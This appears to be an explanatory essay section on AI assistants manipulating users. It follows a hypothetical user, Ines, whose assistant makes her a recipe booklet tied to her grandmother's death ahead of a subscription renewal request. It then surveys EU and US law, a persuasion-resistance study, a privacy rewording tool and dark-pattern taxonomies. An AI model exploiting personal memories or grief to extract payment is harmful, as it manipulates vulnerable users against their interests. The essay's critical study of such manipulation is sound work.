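Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if those techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The same article bans systems that cause such harm by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

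A $20 subscription is very unlikely to count as significant harm, so the booklet is probably legal under Article 5 even if it is manipulative on all four philosophical accounts. However, the European Commission explained in its February 2025 guidelines that Article 5's ban can apply to a system that has learned manipulative techniques without its provider intending it to.

Europe's older directive on unfair commercial practices may suit Ines's case better. Under it, one sign of an aggressive practice is that a trader knowingly exploits a misfortune serious enough to impair a customer's judgement. A company that timed its request for the anniversary of her grandmother's death might be doing that.

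American laws on companion chatbots mostly address dangers other than manipulation. Since November 2025, New York has required companies to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements and adds protections for minors, such as reminders to take breaks. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, covers emotional and relational harms but focuses on companionship and minors.

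Ines already knows that her assistant is software, so reminding her would do little about the booklet. Labels that identify an AI as software also don't seem to make it less persuasive.

### Protecting people from persuasion

Teaching people how language models work may make them harder to persuade. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had people play the part of a model in training by predicting words, imitating sample answers and picking the replies that would earn the highest reward. The exercise also showed them how models use emotional appeals and personalisation. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money without giving a specific cause, and one recommended hotels.

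Among the 274 people in the analysis, those who did the exercise had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than those who watched the video (an odds ratio of 0.58, with a 95% interval of 0.35 to 0.96). If half of the video group were persuaded, about 37% of the exercise group would be. With the 95% interval, that figure could be from 26% to 49%, so the benefit could be large or negligible.

People who did the exercise also seem to have become less likely to donate to the real charity, and an exercise that makes people refuse everything isn't much protection. There are some signs that they became more discerning. Those who still agreed to pay offered the charity an average of $72, compared with $63 among people who had watched the video. They offered the chatbot with no specific cause an average of $43, compared with $61. But these averages leave out everyone who refused, so the people who agreed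 to pay after the exercise may differ from those who agreed after the video.

The chatbots in this study knew only people's demographic details, and people met them in the same session as the exercise. The exercise may be much less useful against a present from an assistant that someone has used for a year.

Another approach is to keep sensitive facts out of the user model. Dash and colleagues propose Attribution Shield, a tool that predicts what an assistant might infer from a message, warns the user and suggests a less revealing version. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" They report that over 94% of the reworded messages kept the original intent without linking the sensitive information to the user.

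The test used messages people had already sent, so it doesn't show whether anyone would use the tool, or whether using it would make them harder to persuade. The tool could also prevent some of the help people want. If Ines had asked only for dumpling recipes with caraway, and never mentioned her grandmother, the assistant couldn't have made the booklet.

Designers could also remove manipulative features from the assistants themselves. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, classifies such features to help designers avoid them. The summary reproduced by the Social Science Research Council describes dark patterns as deceptive or manipulative design choices that may undermine people's autonomy or well-being. The researchers listed 37 of them and examined systems including ChatGPT, Claude and Replika, according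 to Developments Today's *Researchers argue chatbot manipulation deserves its own design vocabulary*. They are concerned about memory features as well as emotional responsiveness.

A list like this gives designers and regulators something to check for, but it doesn't show how much each pattern changes what people do. Some categories are also very broad. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), "Decision & Outcome Manipulation" covers language that subtly steers users toward specific choices. A renewal request that reminded Ines of the booklet would fit this description, but so would many ordinary advertisements.

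A more direct measure would be to stop sales messages from using the user model, and to keep presents well away from requests for money. Ines could still have her recipes, and the company could still ask her to renew in the same words it uses for everyone else. But the company would lose any renewals that came from guilt or charm, so it has little reason to adopt this rule unless customers or regulators demand it.
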